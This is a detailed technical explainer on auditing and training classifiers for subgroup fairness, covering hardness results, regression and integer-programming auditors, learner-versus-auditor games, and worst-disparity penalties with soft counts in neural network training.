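The auditor searches in each direction separately, so its result also shows the direction of the disparity. Scores that take an absolute value discard the direction. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) treats it as an essential part of an audit, so it defines unfairness as the largest signed gap between any two groups.

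### Auditing is hard in the worst case

Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, the many existing proofs that agnostic learning is intractable also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, no polynomial-time auditor works on every dataset when the subgroups are defined by conjunctions or linear threshold rules. This holds for both acceptance rates and false positive rates.

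A proof of this kind needs only some awkward datasets, so it leaves open whether well-behaved data is easier. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) examines Gaussian data, where every protected attribute follows a bell curve. It shows that for linear rules in general, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee anything useful, even if it only has to say whether a badly treated subgroup exists.

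There is an efficient method for linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. It can get within any chosen tolerance of the worst disparity, but its running time is a polynomial whose degree rises as the tolerance shrinks. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Even for these rules, no polynomial-time auditor can achieve a tolerance that shrinks faster than about 1/√(log d), where d is the number of attributes.

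The proof turns a code-breaking problem called Learning With Errors into an audit. In this problem, someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes many noisy equations about it, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The task is to tell these equations from equations with random results. Huang and Juba treat the coefficients of each equation as one person's attributes, and "accept" the person if the equation's result falls in the lower half of its range. If there is a secret, the linear rule that uses it as weights picks out a subgroup with a disparity, whereas no linear rule does if the results are random. A fast and precise auditor could therefore detect whether there is a secret, which cryptographers widely believe cannot be done efficiently. The fastest known algorithm for a closely related problem takes exponential time.

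Neither the efficient method for Gaussian data nor the hardness result transfers directly to lending or hiring. The efficient method considers only subgroups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, which each contain exactly half the population, so it never examines a small minority. Yes-or-no attributes such as sex also do not follow a bell curve. The hard datasets, meanwhile, were constructed to hide their disparity. The equivalence between auditing and learning applies to each dataset separately, so a learning method that predicts decisions well on one dataset also audits well there, even if it would fail on others. Kearns and colleagues list boosting, logistic regression and neural networks among the methods that regularly succeed at problems that are intractable in the worst case.

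### Heuristic auditors

In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression, which is faster than any of these. Their auditor fits a linear formula that uses each person's protected attributes to predict the cost of including them in the subgroup. It then includes everyone whose predicted cost is negative. This produces a linear threshold rule without any search.

An auditor of this kind can understate the worst disparity but can't overstate it, except through sampling error, which a later section covers. Anyone can verify a reported disparity by computing that subgroup's rate, but if the auditor reports nothing, it may have missed a disparity or there may be none. Kearns and colleagues note in their empirical study that the detected disparity is only a lower bound on the true one, so classifiers trained with the auditor may look fairer than they are.

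In the four-cell example, the regression auditor finds nothing, although "black women" is a linear rule with a score of 0.125. Linear regression adds up a separate contribution from each attribute. Neither race nor sex alone predicts the decision, so the fitted formula gives both a weight of zero and predicts the same cost for everyone. If the attributes are categories such as race and sex, the auditor misses fairness gerrymandering in the same way whenever the classifier's acceptance rates are exactly equal across all the marginal groups. Adding a column to the data for each pair of attributes, such as "black and female", would fix this example, but disparities that involve combinations of three attributes could still go undetected.

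Real classifiers rarely balance their marginal groups so exactly, and this auditor did find large disparities in classifiers trained for marginal fairness. Kearns and colleagues also checked it against brute force. On the US communities data, they protected only two attributes, the percentages of white and of black residents, and scored 400 linear rules on a grid of possible weights. For a classifier trained without any fairness requirement, the largest score was 0.028, and 61% of the rules scored above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds of training guided only by the regression auditor, the largest score on the grid was below 0.0028, so the auditor had missed nothing important in this case. Two attributes are an easy test, though, and the same check is impossible with the 18 attributes that the team protected elsewhere.

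### Exact search by integer programming

Němeček and colleagues tested the regression auditor on harder cases by comparing it with mixed-integer optimisation, which can prove that its answer is optimal. This method, also called integer programming, finds the best solution to a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. To search for the worst conjunction, they use one yes-or-no unknown for each attribute value, such as "female" or "over 60", to record whether the conjunction includes it. Constraints make a person a member exactly when they have every included value. The solver then looks for the conjunction with the largest disparity. It works through partial choices, such as including "female", and rules out all the conjunctions consistent with a partial choice as soon as it can show that none has a larger disparity than the largest found so far. When there are no conjunctions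 left to consider, the subgroup with the largest disparity found is the worst-treated one.

The solver therefore covers billions of subgroups while examining only a fraction of them. The table gives the sizes and times from the two papers, all on US Census data.

| Subgroups | People | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 to over 5 billion conjunctions | Up to about 380,000 | 10 minutes | Best subgroup found in all but 13 of 250 runs |
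| 1,229 to 56 million conjunctions | 50,000 | 10 minutes | Best subgroup found on all five datasets (5 minutes was sometimes too short) |
| Linear rules | 50,000 | 10,000 seconds | No proof of the best, but worse-treated subgroups than the regression auditor found |
| Linear rules | 80,329 to 378,817 | 24 hours | Usually worse-treated subgroups than the regression auditor found |

The 13 failures came from three datasets with both many attributes and many people. Two older rule-learning programs, Ripper and BRCG, gave less stable answers on the same task, and these sometimes changed between runs on identical data.

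Linear rules are harder because the solver needs a yes-or-no unknown for every person instead of one for every attribute value. The solver never proved within 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) that it had found the worst subgroup. It typically came close to its final answer within minutes, but on the largest dataset it took about 1.3 hours to find a worse subgroup than the regression auditor had. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair, the public software for the regression method, might certify a classifier as fair when a more thorough search could show that it is unfair. They ran this comparison on the true labels, as if a perfect classifier had made the decisions, so it tests the auditors on realistic data but not on the output of a trained model.

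The two kinds of rule also differ in how easy they are to read. On data about commuting times, the worst conjunction was "white women", while the worst linear rule the solver found was a weighted sum with 18 coefficients.

Hsu and colleagues warn that a commercial solver's finding that no subgroup exceeds the tolerance is not quite conclusive, although in principle it should be. These solvers gain some of their speed from rounded arithmetic and from shortcuts for discarding branches, and either can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. When a solver does find a subgroup, its disparity is as easy to verify as any other subgroup's. Developers can try the exact search with the Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025), which can also check whether the disparity for one named subgroup stays within a chosen tolerance.

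## Training as a game against the worst-treated subgroup

Once an auditor has found the worst-treated subgroup, training has to reduce the disparity for that subgroup without creating a new one for another. Lowering the false positive rate of black men, for instance, may leave white women with the highest rate. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by treating training as a game in which a learner picks classifiers, an auditor picks subgroups to penalise, and each responds to the other over many rounds.

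### The constrained problem

The goal is the most accurate classifier that keeps every disparity within a tolerance γ:

minimise error(D), subject to disparity of g ≤ γ for every subgroup g in G

Here D is a mixture, a list of classifiers with a probability for each. To decide a case, the computer draws one classifier at random using these probabilities and uses its answer. A single classifier is a mixture with one entry. The disparity is the size-weighted gap in false positive rates, but the same method works for acceptance rates.

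A solution always exists if the learner can choose a classifier that accepts everybody or nobody, since such a classifier has no disparities. The difficulty is that there can be far too many constraints to write down, although any dataset yields only finitely many distinct ones, even for linear rules.

### From constraints to a game

A standard way to handle constraints is to move them into the quantity being minimised. Write s(g) for the signed disparity, which is positive if the subgroup's false positive rate is above the overall rate and negative if it is below. Each subgroup then has two constraints, s(g) ≤ γ and −s(g) ≤ γ. Give each constraint its own weight of zero or more, and add up the weighted violations:

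L = error(D) + sum over g of [w⁺(g) × (s(g) − γ) + w⁻(g) × (−s(g) − γ)]

This sum is called the Lagrangian. Suppose an opponent sets the weights to make L as large as possible. If D meets every constraint, both brackets are zero or negative for every subgroup, so the opponent can do no better than set all the weights to zero, and L equals the error. If D breaks any constraint, the opponent can increase L without limit by raising that constraint's weight. A learner that minimises L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

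The result is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses D to make L small and the auditor chooses the weights to make L large.

Unlimited weights are awkward for a computer, so Kearns and colleagues cap their total at a number C. The auditor's best choice is then to put the whole of C on the constraint with the largest violation, or to use no weight at all if there is no violation. Substituting that choice into L gives

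error(D) + C × max(0, largest disparity − γ)

This is a penalty on worst-group disparity with weight C, except that disparities up to γ are not penalised. The game is therefore one way to minimise that penalty.

With the cap, a learner may prefer to break a constraint and accept the penalty. But Kearns and colleagues prove that if neither side can gain more than ν by changing its choice, the error is within 2ν of the best possible and no disparity exceeds γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

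### Why the solution is a mixture

Suppose half the people in each of the four cells of race and sex have negative labels, and the learner has four classifiers to choose from. Two of them accept everybody and nobody. The other two, A and B, accept everyone with a positive label but also make some mistakes:

| | False positive rate, black men and white women | False positive rate, black women and white men | Error | Largest disparity in any cell |
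|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0.025 |
| Classifier B | 0% | 40% | 10% | 0.025 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0 |

If γ is 0 and the learner must pick one classifier, only the two useless ones qualify, and both have an error of 50%. The coin toss also has no disparity, but its error is only 10%. It has no disparity because a mixture's rates are averages of its members' rates, so disparities in opposite directions cancel.

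Without mixtures, the game might also never settle. If the learner picks A, the auditor penalises the high rate among black men. The learner then switches to B, the auditor penalises the high rate among black women, and the learner switches back. With the coin toss, the auditor has nothing left to penalise and the learner has no reason to change. A pair of choices that neither side can improve on is called an equilibrium. A finite zero-sum game always has one if both sides can use mixtures, which for the auditor means spreading the total weight over several subgroups.

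### One round of play

The version that Kearns and colleagues ran is called fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. One round goes as follows:

1. Average the auditor's weights over all earlier rounds. If C is 10 and the auditor put all of it on black men's high false positive rate in two of ten rounds, and used no weight in the others, the average weight is 2.
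2. Work out what it costs the learner to accept each person. Accepting someone with a positive label costs −1, because it avoids an error. Accepting someone with a negative label costs 1, adjusted for the penalties.
3. Train a new classifier that minimises the total cost, using protected and unprotected features.
4. Form a mixture in which every classifier from the earlier rounds is equally likely, and search for the subgroup with the largest disparity.
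5. If that disparity exceeds γ, put the whole weight C on the subgroup for this round. Otherwise use no weight.

After the last round, the output is the equal mixture of all the classifiers.

The adjustment in step 2 for a subgroup whose rate is too high is

average weight × (1 if the person is a member, otherwise 0, minus the subgroup's share of all people with negative labels)

If black men are a quarter of the people with negative labels and their average weight is 2, wrongly accepting a black man counts as 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 errors. Wrongly accepting anyone else counts as 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 errors. The new classifier will tend to produce fewer false positives among black men and more among everyone else, and both changes narrow the gap.

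The averaging in step 1 helps prevent overcorrection. With a weight of 10 instead of 2, the costs would be 8.5 and −1.5, so the learner would benefit from wrongly accepting people outside the subgroup. Such overcorrection is likely early in the game, when there are few rounds to average over. In Kearns and colleagues' two-attribute test on the US communities data, the first classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often for mostly white communities. By round 7 the classifier was making this error more often for mostly black communities, and by round 13 the pattern had reversed again. The swings then became smaller.

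### Guaranteed speed or cheap rounds

Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm with a stronger guarantee, in which the learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round, the learner adds random noise to the losses before choosing the classifier with the lowest loss. The noise stops the auditor from exploiting predictable choices and ensures that the learner has low regret, meaning that its average result is almost as good as that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight. The auditor makes its best response to the learner's current mixture of classifiers. Under these conditions, the averages of both sides' choices approach an equilibrium.

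The number of rounds that this takes is polynomial in the size of the problem:

T = 4 × √n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

where n is the number of people, ν is the accuracy and δ is the chance of failure. For the 1,994 US communities, an accuracy of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 66 billion rounds. Each round also requires training many classifiers, because the noise defines the learner's mixture only implicitly and the auditor needs a large sample from it. A bound like this describes the worst case, and real runs might finish much sooner. But Kearns and colleagues did not test this algorithm in either of their studies.

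Fictitious play needs only one new classifier and one audit per round, and it uses no random noise, so repeated runs give the same result. But the general convergence proof guarantees an equilibrium only in the limit. Kearns and colleagues wrote in 2018 that mathematicians expected fictitious play to converge quickly under fairly general conditions. In the best-known form of this idea, Samuel Karlin proposed in 1959 that the amount the players could gain by changing their choices shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it would take four times as many rounds.

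That conjecture has been disproved. A 2014 counterexample relied on an adversary who decided every tie between equally good choices, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten options per player that has no ties after the first step and converges only as fast as 1/t^(1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single rate of the form 1/t^c, with c > 0, is guaranteed for all games. One of their games has 76 options per player and converges as 1/t^(1/8), so halving the remaining gain takes 256 times as many rounds.

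Because of these games, a user can't rely on a general theorem and has to check convergence on each dataset. But the games were designed to be slow, so they aren't evidence that fairness games are slow. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) applies the same idea to programs that learn sequences of decisions. It also uses fictitious play in its experiments and reports that the method performs well, although the alternatives have stronger guarantees.

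### One weight for every group

The game grew out of an earlier method for short lists of groups. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, reduce fair classification to a series of ordinary training problems with adjusted costs, as in step 3 above. The learner again picks the cheapest classifier in each round, but the other side keeps a separate weight for every constraint and changes all of them a little at a time:

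weight of k = B × exp(θ(k)) / (1 + sum over all j of exp(θ(j)))

Here B caps the total weight, and θ(k) is a step size times the running total of how far the learner's classifiers have violated constraint k. Groups with large running totals get most of the weight, but the others keep some. These are softmax weights, except that the 1 in the denominator allows their total to stay below B.

Unlike fictitious play, the gradual updates guarantee that the possible gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. The algorithm computes this gain in every round, so it can stop as soon as the result is accurate enough. The bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from 4 groups to 56 million would raise it by a factor of about eight.

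However, in each of those rounds the computer would have to update a weight for each of the 56 million groups, in both directions. The auditor in the game of Kearns and colleagues avoids this by searching for one subgroup at a time, so the computer only has to store the subgroups already found. The drawback is that the result depends on the quality of the search.

Agarwal and colleagues also do not weight a group's disparity by its size. They limit the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate, and give smaller groups a looser tolerance to allow for sampling error.

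They tested the method on four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. They held back a quarter of each dataset for testing. On this held-back data, their method matched or beat three older techniques, and almost all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative increase in error was on Dutch census data. Only one experiment involved intersections, with four groups defined by gender and a two-way split of race, so the results provide little evidence about large subgroup classes.

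### Communities and Crime

Kearns and colleagues first tested fictitious play on the US Communities and Crime dataset. The task is to predict which communities are in the top 30% for violent crime, so predicting "low" for every community gives an error of 30%. The learner chose linear threshold classifiers over 122 features. The auditor searched linear rules over 18 protected attributes, using the regression method described earlier. They set C to 10.

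The team ran the game with tolerances from 0 to 0.029. Error and unfairness swung widely at first. Most of the error curves had flattened after 6,000 rounds, and most runs had roughly converged after 8,000. The largest disparity usually settled close to the chosen tolerance, as the theory predicts.

Every round of every run gives a mixture with an error and a largest disparity. Kearns and colleagues collected these pairs and kept the ones that no other pair beat on both counts. The trade-off curve runs from an error of about 12% with a disparity of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no detected disparity, which is still clearly better than guessing "low" every time.

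The curve is steep at first and then flattens. In their later empirical study, Kearns and colleagues report that the largest disparity on this dataset fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup whose members with negative labels make up 10% of all communities, this means the gap in false positive rates fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Removing the remaining disparity raises the error by about another 5 percentage points, more than the 4 points added by the earlier reduction.

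These figures also help explain why a cap of C = 10 was enough. At that value, the theorem only limits disparity to γ + 0.1 or more, which is uninformative because the classifier trained without any fairness requirement has a disparity of 0.026. But a penalty only needs to exceed the reduction in error that the learner gets by breaking the constraint. On the first part of the curve, each additional 0.01 of disparity reduces error by about 2 points and adds 10 points in penalties. On the last part, the reduction in error is also about 10 points, so a much smaller C would probably have failed for the strictest tolerances. The team tried larger values and found no important differences.

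### Four datasets compared

The empirical study repeated the experiment on three more datasets. To make errors easier to compare, the team cut the bar exam and income data down to about 2,000 people each, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Error of the best constant guess | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 30% | Within thousands of rounds |
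| Bar exam results | 2,053 | 4 | 49% | Within thousands of rounds |
| Income | 2,021 | 3 | 50% | Not after about 180,000 rounds |
| Course performance | 396 | 5 | 47% | Less clear than on the first two |

On the income data, the error was still fluctuating after 180,000 rounds, and a looser tolerance did not reliably lower it. This dataset has the fewest protected attributes of the four, so the number of subgroups can't fully explain these results. Kearns and colleagues suspect the cause is the regression methods used in place of exact optimisation. They argue that the algorithm is useful even when it fails to converge, because its rounds still produce a varied set of classifiers to choose from.

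The increase in error from reducing disparity varied widely between datasets. From one end of the trade-off curve to the other, the error rose by nearly 10 percentage points on Communities and Crime but by less than 2 on course performance. On the bar exam data the curve was close to a straight line, so equal reductions in disparity raised the error by about the same amount. On the income and course performance data, some stretches of the curve had small increases in error for a given reduction in disparity, and others had large ones.

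This study's marginal-only classifiers, described earlier, were trained with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. The contrast with the game is clearest for course performance, where the game reduced the largest detected subgroup disparity to 0 while adding about 2 points of error. The marginal method never got the disparity below 0.002 and added more than 3 points.

In a few cases, a classifier from the marginal method was slightly better on both error and subgroup fairness than anything the game had produced. This would be impossible with exact optimisation, because the game searches for the best trade-off between those two quantities. The differences were small, but they show that the game's curves are not the best achievable. Subgroup fairness may therefore increase error on the training data by less than the curves indicate.

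### Training with exact constraints

Němeček and colleagues (2026) replace both regression methods with mixed-integer optimisation, the exact technique they also use for auditing. The solver's unknowns are a yes-or-no decision for each person and the numbers that define the classifier. It minimises the error, counting positive and negative labels equally, while keeping every subgroup's false positive disparity within γ. Each subgroup adds a single linear constraint, because its disparity is a weighted sum of the decisions.

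Writing out 56 million such constraints would be hopeless, so the solver adds them only when it needs them:

1. Look for an accurate classifier that satisfies the constraints added so far. At the start there are none.
2. Search for a subgroup whose disparity under this classifier exceeds γ.
3. If the search finds one, add its constraint, which rules out the classifier, and go back to step 1.
4. If the search finds none, keep the classifier as the best so far and continue looking for a more accurate one.

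This method has the same back-and-forth structure as the game, but it imposes a strict limit for each subgroup as soon as the search finds it, rather than a penalty that the learner can weigh against accuracy. It also produces a single classifier instead of a mixture of classifiers.

The team tested the method on five prediction tasks from 2018 US Census data for California, using 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing in each run. The solver had four hours, with up to five minutes for each subgroup search. Very few constraints turned out to be necessary:

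| Task | Possible conjunctions | Average number of conjunctions constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Public health insurance | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |
| Moving house | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Commuting time | 47,339 | 5.0 |

No run needed more than 47, even when the subgroups were linear rules. Limiting the worst few subgroups seems to keep the others within the tolerance too, probably because so many of them overlap.

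The tolerance was 0.01, except on the moving-house data, where an ordinary classifier already met it and the team used 0.005. On the training data, the largest disparity among conjunctions met the tolerance almost exactly. On the test data it was often slightly higher, though mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance and well below that of a classifier trained without constraints. Accuracy fell modestly, and on some tasks negligibly. Constraining linear rules instead of conjunctions usually kept the conjunctions within the tolerance on the test data as well, but with some loss of accuracy.

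On the health insurance data, GerryFair, which trains classifiers by fictitious play, was less accurate and exceeded the tolerance on the training data, even for conjunctions. However, it ran for only 2,880 rounds, a limit set to keep the running times similar, and it still often took almost eight hours rather than four. On Communities and Crime, the game needed 6,000 to 8,000 rounds to converge. The comparison therefore shows which method does better within a few hours, but not how GerryFair would do if it ran until it converged.

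Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy works badly as a training constraint, even though it picks the same worst subgroup as the size-weighted disparity. It divides by the numbers of accepted and rejected people, which change with the classifier. Expressing this division takes extra unknowns for every person, and the solver often had trouble finding any acceptable classifier in time.

The main restriction is the kind of classifier the method can train. The experiments used linear classifiers and short lists of rules, and with only three rules the solver sometimes failed to find a good model within four hours. This may be acceptable to those who want a model that people can read. A small penalty on each feature used cut the number of features by more than half on average, mostly with little change in accuracy. Large neural networks are far too big for the method, although Němeček and colleagues suggest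 that their subgroup search could be combined with gradient-based training.

### Retraining, imperfect searches and decisions by chance

Each round of the game trains a new classifier. This is fast for linear regression on 2,000 records, but 8,000 rounds with a model that takes an hour to train would take about 11 months. Neural networks therefore usually need a penalty applied within a single training run.

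The guarantees for both of Kearns and colleagues' algorithms also assume oracles, meaning procedures that always find the classifier with the lowest loss (for the learner) and the worst-treated subgroup (for the auditor). Neither exists for realistic problems. If the learner's procedure falls short, the error is higher than necessary, but anyone can see it. A disparity that the auditor misses stays hidden, so it makes sense to use a fast auditor during training and a slower, more thorough one on the final classifier.

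Randomised decisions raise a different problem. In the example with classifiers A and B, the coin toss is fair only on average over many tosses. If a lender tossed the coin once a day and used the chosen classifier for all that day's applicants, each day's decisions would be as unequal as those of a single classifier. The lender therefore has to draw a classifier separately for each applicant. Two identical applicants may then get different decisions, and a rejected applicant has a reason to apply again.

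Replacing the draw with a majority vote among the classifiers does not solve this. Suppose 60% of the classifiers in a mixture accept every member of one subgroup, and 40% accept every member of another. Under the random draw, the two subgroups' acceptance rates differ by 20 points, but a majority vote would accept everyone in the first subgroup and nobody in the second.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that a single fixed classifier is sometimes preferable to a mixture, even if it is less accurate or slightly less fair. To find one, they train a classifier for each point on a grid of possible weights and let the user choose. In their tests, the chosen classifiers did almost as well on new data as the mixtures. When the goal is equal acceptance rates, the grid has one dimension if there are two groups and three dimensions if there are four. They considered three dimensions to require too much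 computation, so the approach is infeasible for a large subgroup class.

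## Adding the worst disparity to a neural network's training loss

Retraining a large neural network for every round of the game would usually take too long. The alternative is to train it once, with the worst disparity as part of its loss. The computer then minimises

prediction loss + λ × (largest disparity of any subgroup in G)

where λ is the penalty weight. The second term is the worst-group disparity penalty. The game minimises nearly the same sum, but here the result is a single network instead of a mixture, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

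### One training step

A single step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of people to get a score between 0 and 1 for each.
2. Compute the overall acceptance rate and the rate in each subgroup.
3. Find the subgroup with the largest gap, by checking a list or by running an auditor.
4. Work out how this gap would change if each person's score rose slightly, and trace those effects back through the network to its parameters.
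5. Add λ times this gradient to the gradient of the prediction loss, and move the parameters a small step downhill.

Suppose the worst subgroup contains 50 of 1,000 people and its rate is too low. Suppose also that a group's rate is its average score and that the penalty has no size weight. Raising one member's score by 0.01 raises the subgroup's average by 0.0002 and the overall average by 0.00001, narrowing the gap by 0.00019. Lowering a non-member's score by 0.01 narrows the gap by only 0.00001. The penalty therefore pushes each member's score up 19 times as hard as it pushes each non-member's score down. But there are 19 times as many non-members, so the total push is the same in both directions. Training may therefore close part of the gap by accepting fewer people outside the subgroup, a problem known as levelling down (covered in a later section). A full size weight would make every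 push 20 times weaker, because the subgroup is a twentieth of the population.

Networks usually train on small random batches of perhaps 64 or 256 people, and a batch may contain few or no members of a subgroup. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that this biases the penalty upwards. For two groups and a broad family of distances between their predictions, the average penalty computed from a sample is never below the true one. For example, if two groups each have a 50% acceptance rate and a batch contains eight members of each, their rates in the batch will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. Taking the maximum over many subgroups makes the bias worse because it selects the largest of many noisy gaps.

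Rychener and colleagues remove the bias by using certain squared distances, for which a carefully constructed batch gives a gradient that is correct on average. A simpler approach is to compute the subgroup rates from the whole training set. SAFER, the method *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes for penalising disparities during training, does this once per pass through the data.

### From yes-or-no decisions to soft counts

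Step 4 fails if the rates come from yes-or-no decisions. If the threshold is 0.5 and a score rises from 0.42 to 0.43, the decision stays the same, and so does every subgroup's rate. A rate jumps when a score crosses the threshold and has zero slope everywhere else, so the penalty has no effect on training, however large λ is.

Averaging the scores themselves instead of the decisions, as in the example of 50 people above, can understate or overstate the disparity in decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in another scores 0.51, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but the classifier rejects the whole first group and accepts the whole second group. If the groups score 0.70 and 0.95 instead, the averages differ by 0.25, but the classifier accepts everyone in both. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that no constant multiplier can correct both errors.

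Other stand-ins can be less accurate. One popular choice replaces each decision with the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which has no upper or lower limit. Suppose one group has nine people at −1 and one at +9, and another has five at −1 and five at +1. Both groups average 0, so the penalty is zero, but their acceptance rates are 10% and 50%. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trace both unfair results and unstable training to people far from the boundary, and recommend functions with a limited range.

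A soft count has such a range. It replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth step:

soft count = sum over members of 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − threshold) / h))

Someone exactly at the threshold counts as half an acceptance, someone well above it as nearly one, and someone well below it as nearly zero. A smaller smoothing width h makes the step steeper. Dividing the soft count by the size of the subgroup gives a soft acceptance rate. For false positive rates, the sum includes only members with negative labels.

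The table compares the gap between two groups, in percentage points, under each method. Everyone in a group has the same score, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Scores in the two groups | Decisions | Raw scores | Soft counts, h = 0.05 | Soft counts, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 100 | 20 | 76 | 100 |
| 0.70 and 0.95 | 0 | 25 | 2 | 0 |

Soft counts are closer to the decisions in every row, but with a width of 0.05, the value SAFER uses, they still miss most of the gap when all the scores are very close to the threshold.

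*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives a bound on this error. Let L be the highest density of scores in either group within a distance δ of the threshold. Then

|soft gap − true gap| ≤ 4 × L × h × ln 2 + 2 × exp(−δ / h)

If both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1 and δ can be 0.5. The bound is then about 14 percentage points for h = 0.05 and 3 points for h = 0.01. If scores are bunched around the threshold, L is large and the bound may be too loose to be useful, as in the first row of the table.

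Making h very small also has a drawback, because the penalty then acts only on the few people whose scores are very close to the threshold. A person's score affects the soft count most at the threshold, where the slope is 1/(4h), and the effect fades quickly on either side. With h = 0.05, the slope is 5 at the threshold, 2.1 at a score of 0.60 and 0.002 at 0.95. This directs training towards people whose decisions could easily change, whereas raw scores give everyone a slope of 1, including people whose decisions are in no doubt. But with h = 0.01, the slope at 0.60 is already down to 0.005.

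The smoothing must also be centred on the final classifier's threshold, so the designer must choose that threshold before training.

A bound on the true disparity helps only if the smooth version is small at the end of training, and a penalty doesn't ensure this. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) therefore imposes a strict limit on the smooth version instead of adding it to the loss.

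### How much soft counts help

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested soft counts by training SAFER with and without them on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To make the test hard, it used 4,522 people for training and about 228 overlapping subgroups defined by race, sex, age and country of origin, with an average of 20 people per subgroup. The penalty was on gaps in true positive rates, which depend only on people with positive labels, and each subgroup had about five of them on average.

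Log loss measured prediction quality. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to what actually happened. The disparity measure used yes-or-no decisions on new people and counted only the part of each gap too large to be sampling error. When the average disparity was reduced to about 0.001, the network's log loss was about 0.43 with soft counts and about 0.57 with raw scores.

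About 24.8% of the people in the data have high incomes, and a model that predicted that probability for everyone would have a log loss of 0.56. Without soft counts, the network therefore lost essentially all of its predictive value in reaching this level of fairness.

Soft counts helped much less on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, where they lowered log loss by 0.01 to 0.02 at the same disparity. On a small German credit dataset, the penalty with raw scores was too weak to change the network. SAFER penalises an average over subgroups instead of the maximum, so these results support soft counts but don't test a penalty on the worst disparity.

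### How a hard maximum steers training

The slope of a maximum is the slope of whichever item is largest. The penalty therefore corrects only the current worst subgroup, even when another subgroup's disparity is almost as large. When a different subgroup becomes the worst, the direction of the correction changes abruptly.

Suppose subgroups A and B have acceptance rates 20 and 10 percentage points below the overall rate. One of the network's parameters, x, shifts acceptances from B to A, so that the gaps are 0.20 − x and 0.10 + x. The largest gap is smallest at x = 0.05, where both are 0.15. If the prediction loss plays no part and each training step changes x by 0.02, training goes like this:

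| Step | x | Gap for A | Gap for B | Subgroup corrected next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.12 | A |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | B |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 | A |

From step 2 on, x alternates between 0.04 and 0.06 without reaching 0.05, and the largest gap stays at 0.16. Smaller steps would reduce the swings but slow early training. In the game, averaging over past rounds damps similar swings, but a single network has no such average. Another remedy, covered in the next section, is to replace the maximum with a smooth version that corrects several subgroups at once.

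Penalising the mean squared disparity avoids the jumps. In this example, its slope is the gap for B minus the gap for A. The slope rises from −0.10 to zero as x approaches 0.05, so training can settle there.

The drawback of the squared penalty is that the worst subgroup has less influence on training when there are many subgroups. Suppose one subgroup has a gap of 0.20 and 99 others have gaps of 0.02. Squaring weights each subgroup's gradient in proportion to its gap, so the worst subgroup gets ten times the weight of any other but only 9% of the total. A hard maximum would give it 100%. The squared penalty also puts less weight on a subgroup as its gap closes, while a maximum keeps the same weight on the worst subgroup until its gap is zero.

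*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compared SAFER with a mean squared penalty on raw scores. Among the settings that at least halved the average disparity on Adult, the lowest log loss was 0.383 for SAFER and 0.411 for the squared penalty. SAFER also had a lower log loss on the other four datasets, though by less than 0.01 on each. Its advantage comes partly from using soft counts and partly from largely ignoring gaps that could be due to chance.

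### Group DRO and worst-group loss

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is easy to confuse with this penalty because it also uses a maximum over groups. But it minimises the worst-group loss:

minimise the largest value, over all groups g, of (average prediction loss in g)

Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) for neural networks in 2020. It has no separate fairness term, and so no λ. It compares how well the network predicts for each group, rather than how often it accepts people from each group.

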